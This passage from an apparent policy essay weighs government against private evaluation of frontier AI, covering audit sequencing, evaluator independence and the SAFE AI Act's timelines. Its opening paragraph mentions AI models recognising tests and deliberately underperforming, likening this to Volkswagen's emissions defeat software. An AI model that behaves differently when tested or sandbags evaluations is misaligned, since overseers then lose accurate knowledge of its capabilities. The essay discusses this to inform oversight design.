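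Standard tests also have a weakness, because companies can design products to suit them. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, even though nobody designed them to. A shared body would therefore have to look for deliberate underperformance and keep changing its tests, which would make scores harder to compare over time.

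The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), responding to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, objects that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods nobody has developed yet. It argues that the blueprint's duties would have to come in a particular order. A law that required audits first could produce many certificates based on little evidence. That is a good reason to fund the science now, but a weaker reason to delay audit requirements, because developers already use the same immature methods to decide whether their safety commitments have been triggered.

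### Government evaluators

A government can demand access, pay evaluators from taxes and keep them on after an unwelcome finding. Private evaluators now have none of these advantages. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

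Secrecy is also easier to manage when the government does the testing. Officials with security clearances can test a model for weapons knowledge without publishing the questions, and a regulator can see trade secrets that a company would never show to a rival's former employee. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would resemble bank supervisors in this respect.

The main objection is that governments have interests too. They buy AI for their armed forces, compete with other countries and want the economy to grow. An administration could pressure its evaluators to pass a favoured company's model or fail a critic's, and after the dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American officials know they can lose their jobs over an unwelcome number. A secret framework makes such pressure harder to notice. The protections statisticians have won, including fixed methods and limits on dismissal,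 would be at least as useful to government AI evaluators.

Expertise is also a problem. Developers can offer salaries that no civil service can match, and an official who hopes to work for a developer later may be reluctant to upset it. Requiring officials to wait before joining a developer would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit. Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors under public oversight, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments being skilled and fast enough.

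Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately. In June 2025, 18 months before the draft appeared, OpenAI had not yet treated any model as High in biology. By September 2026, it had released a model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity.
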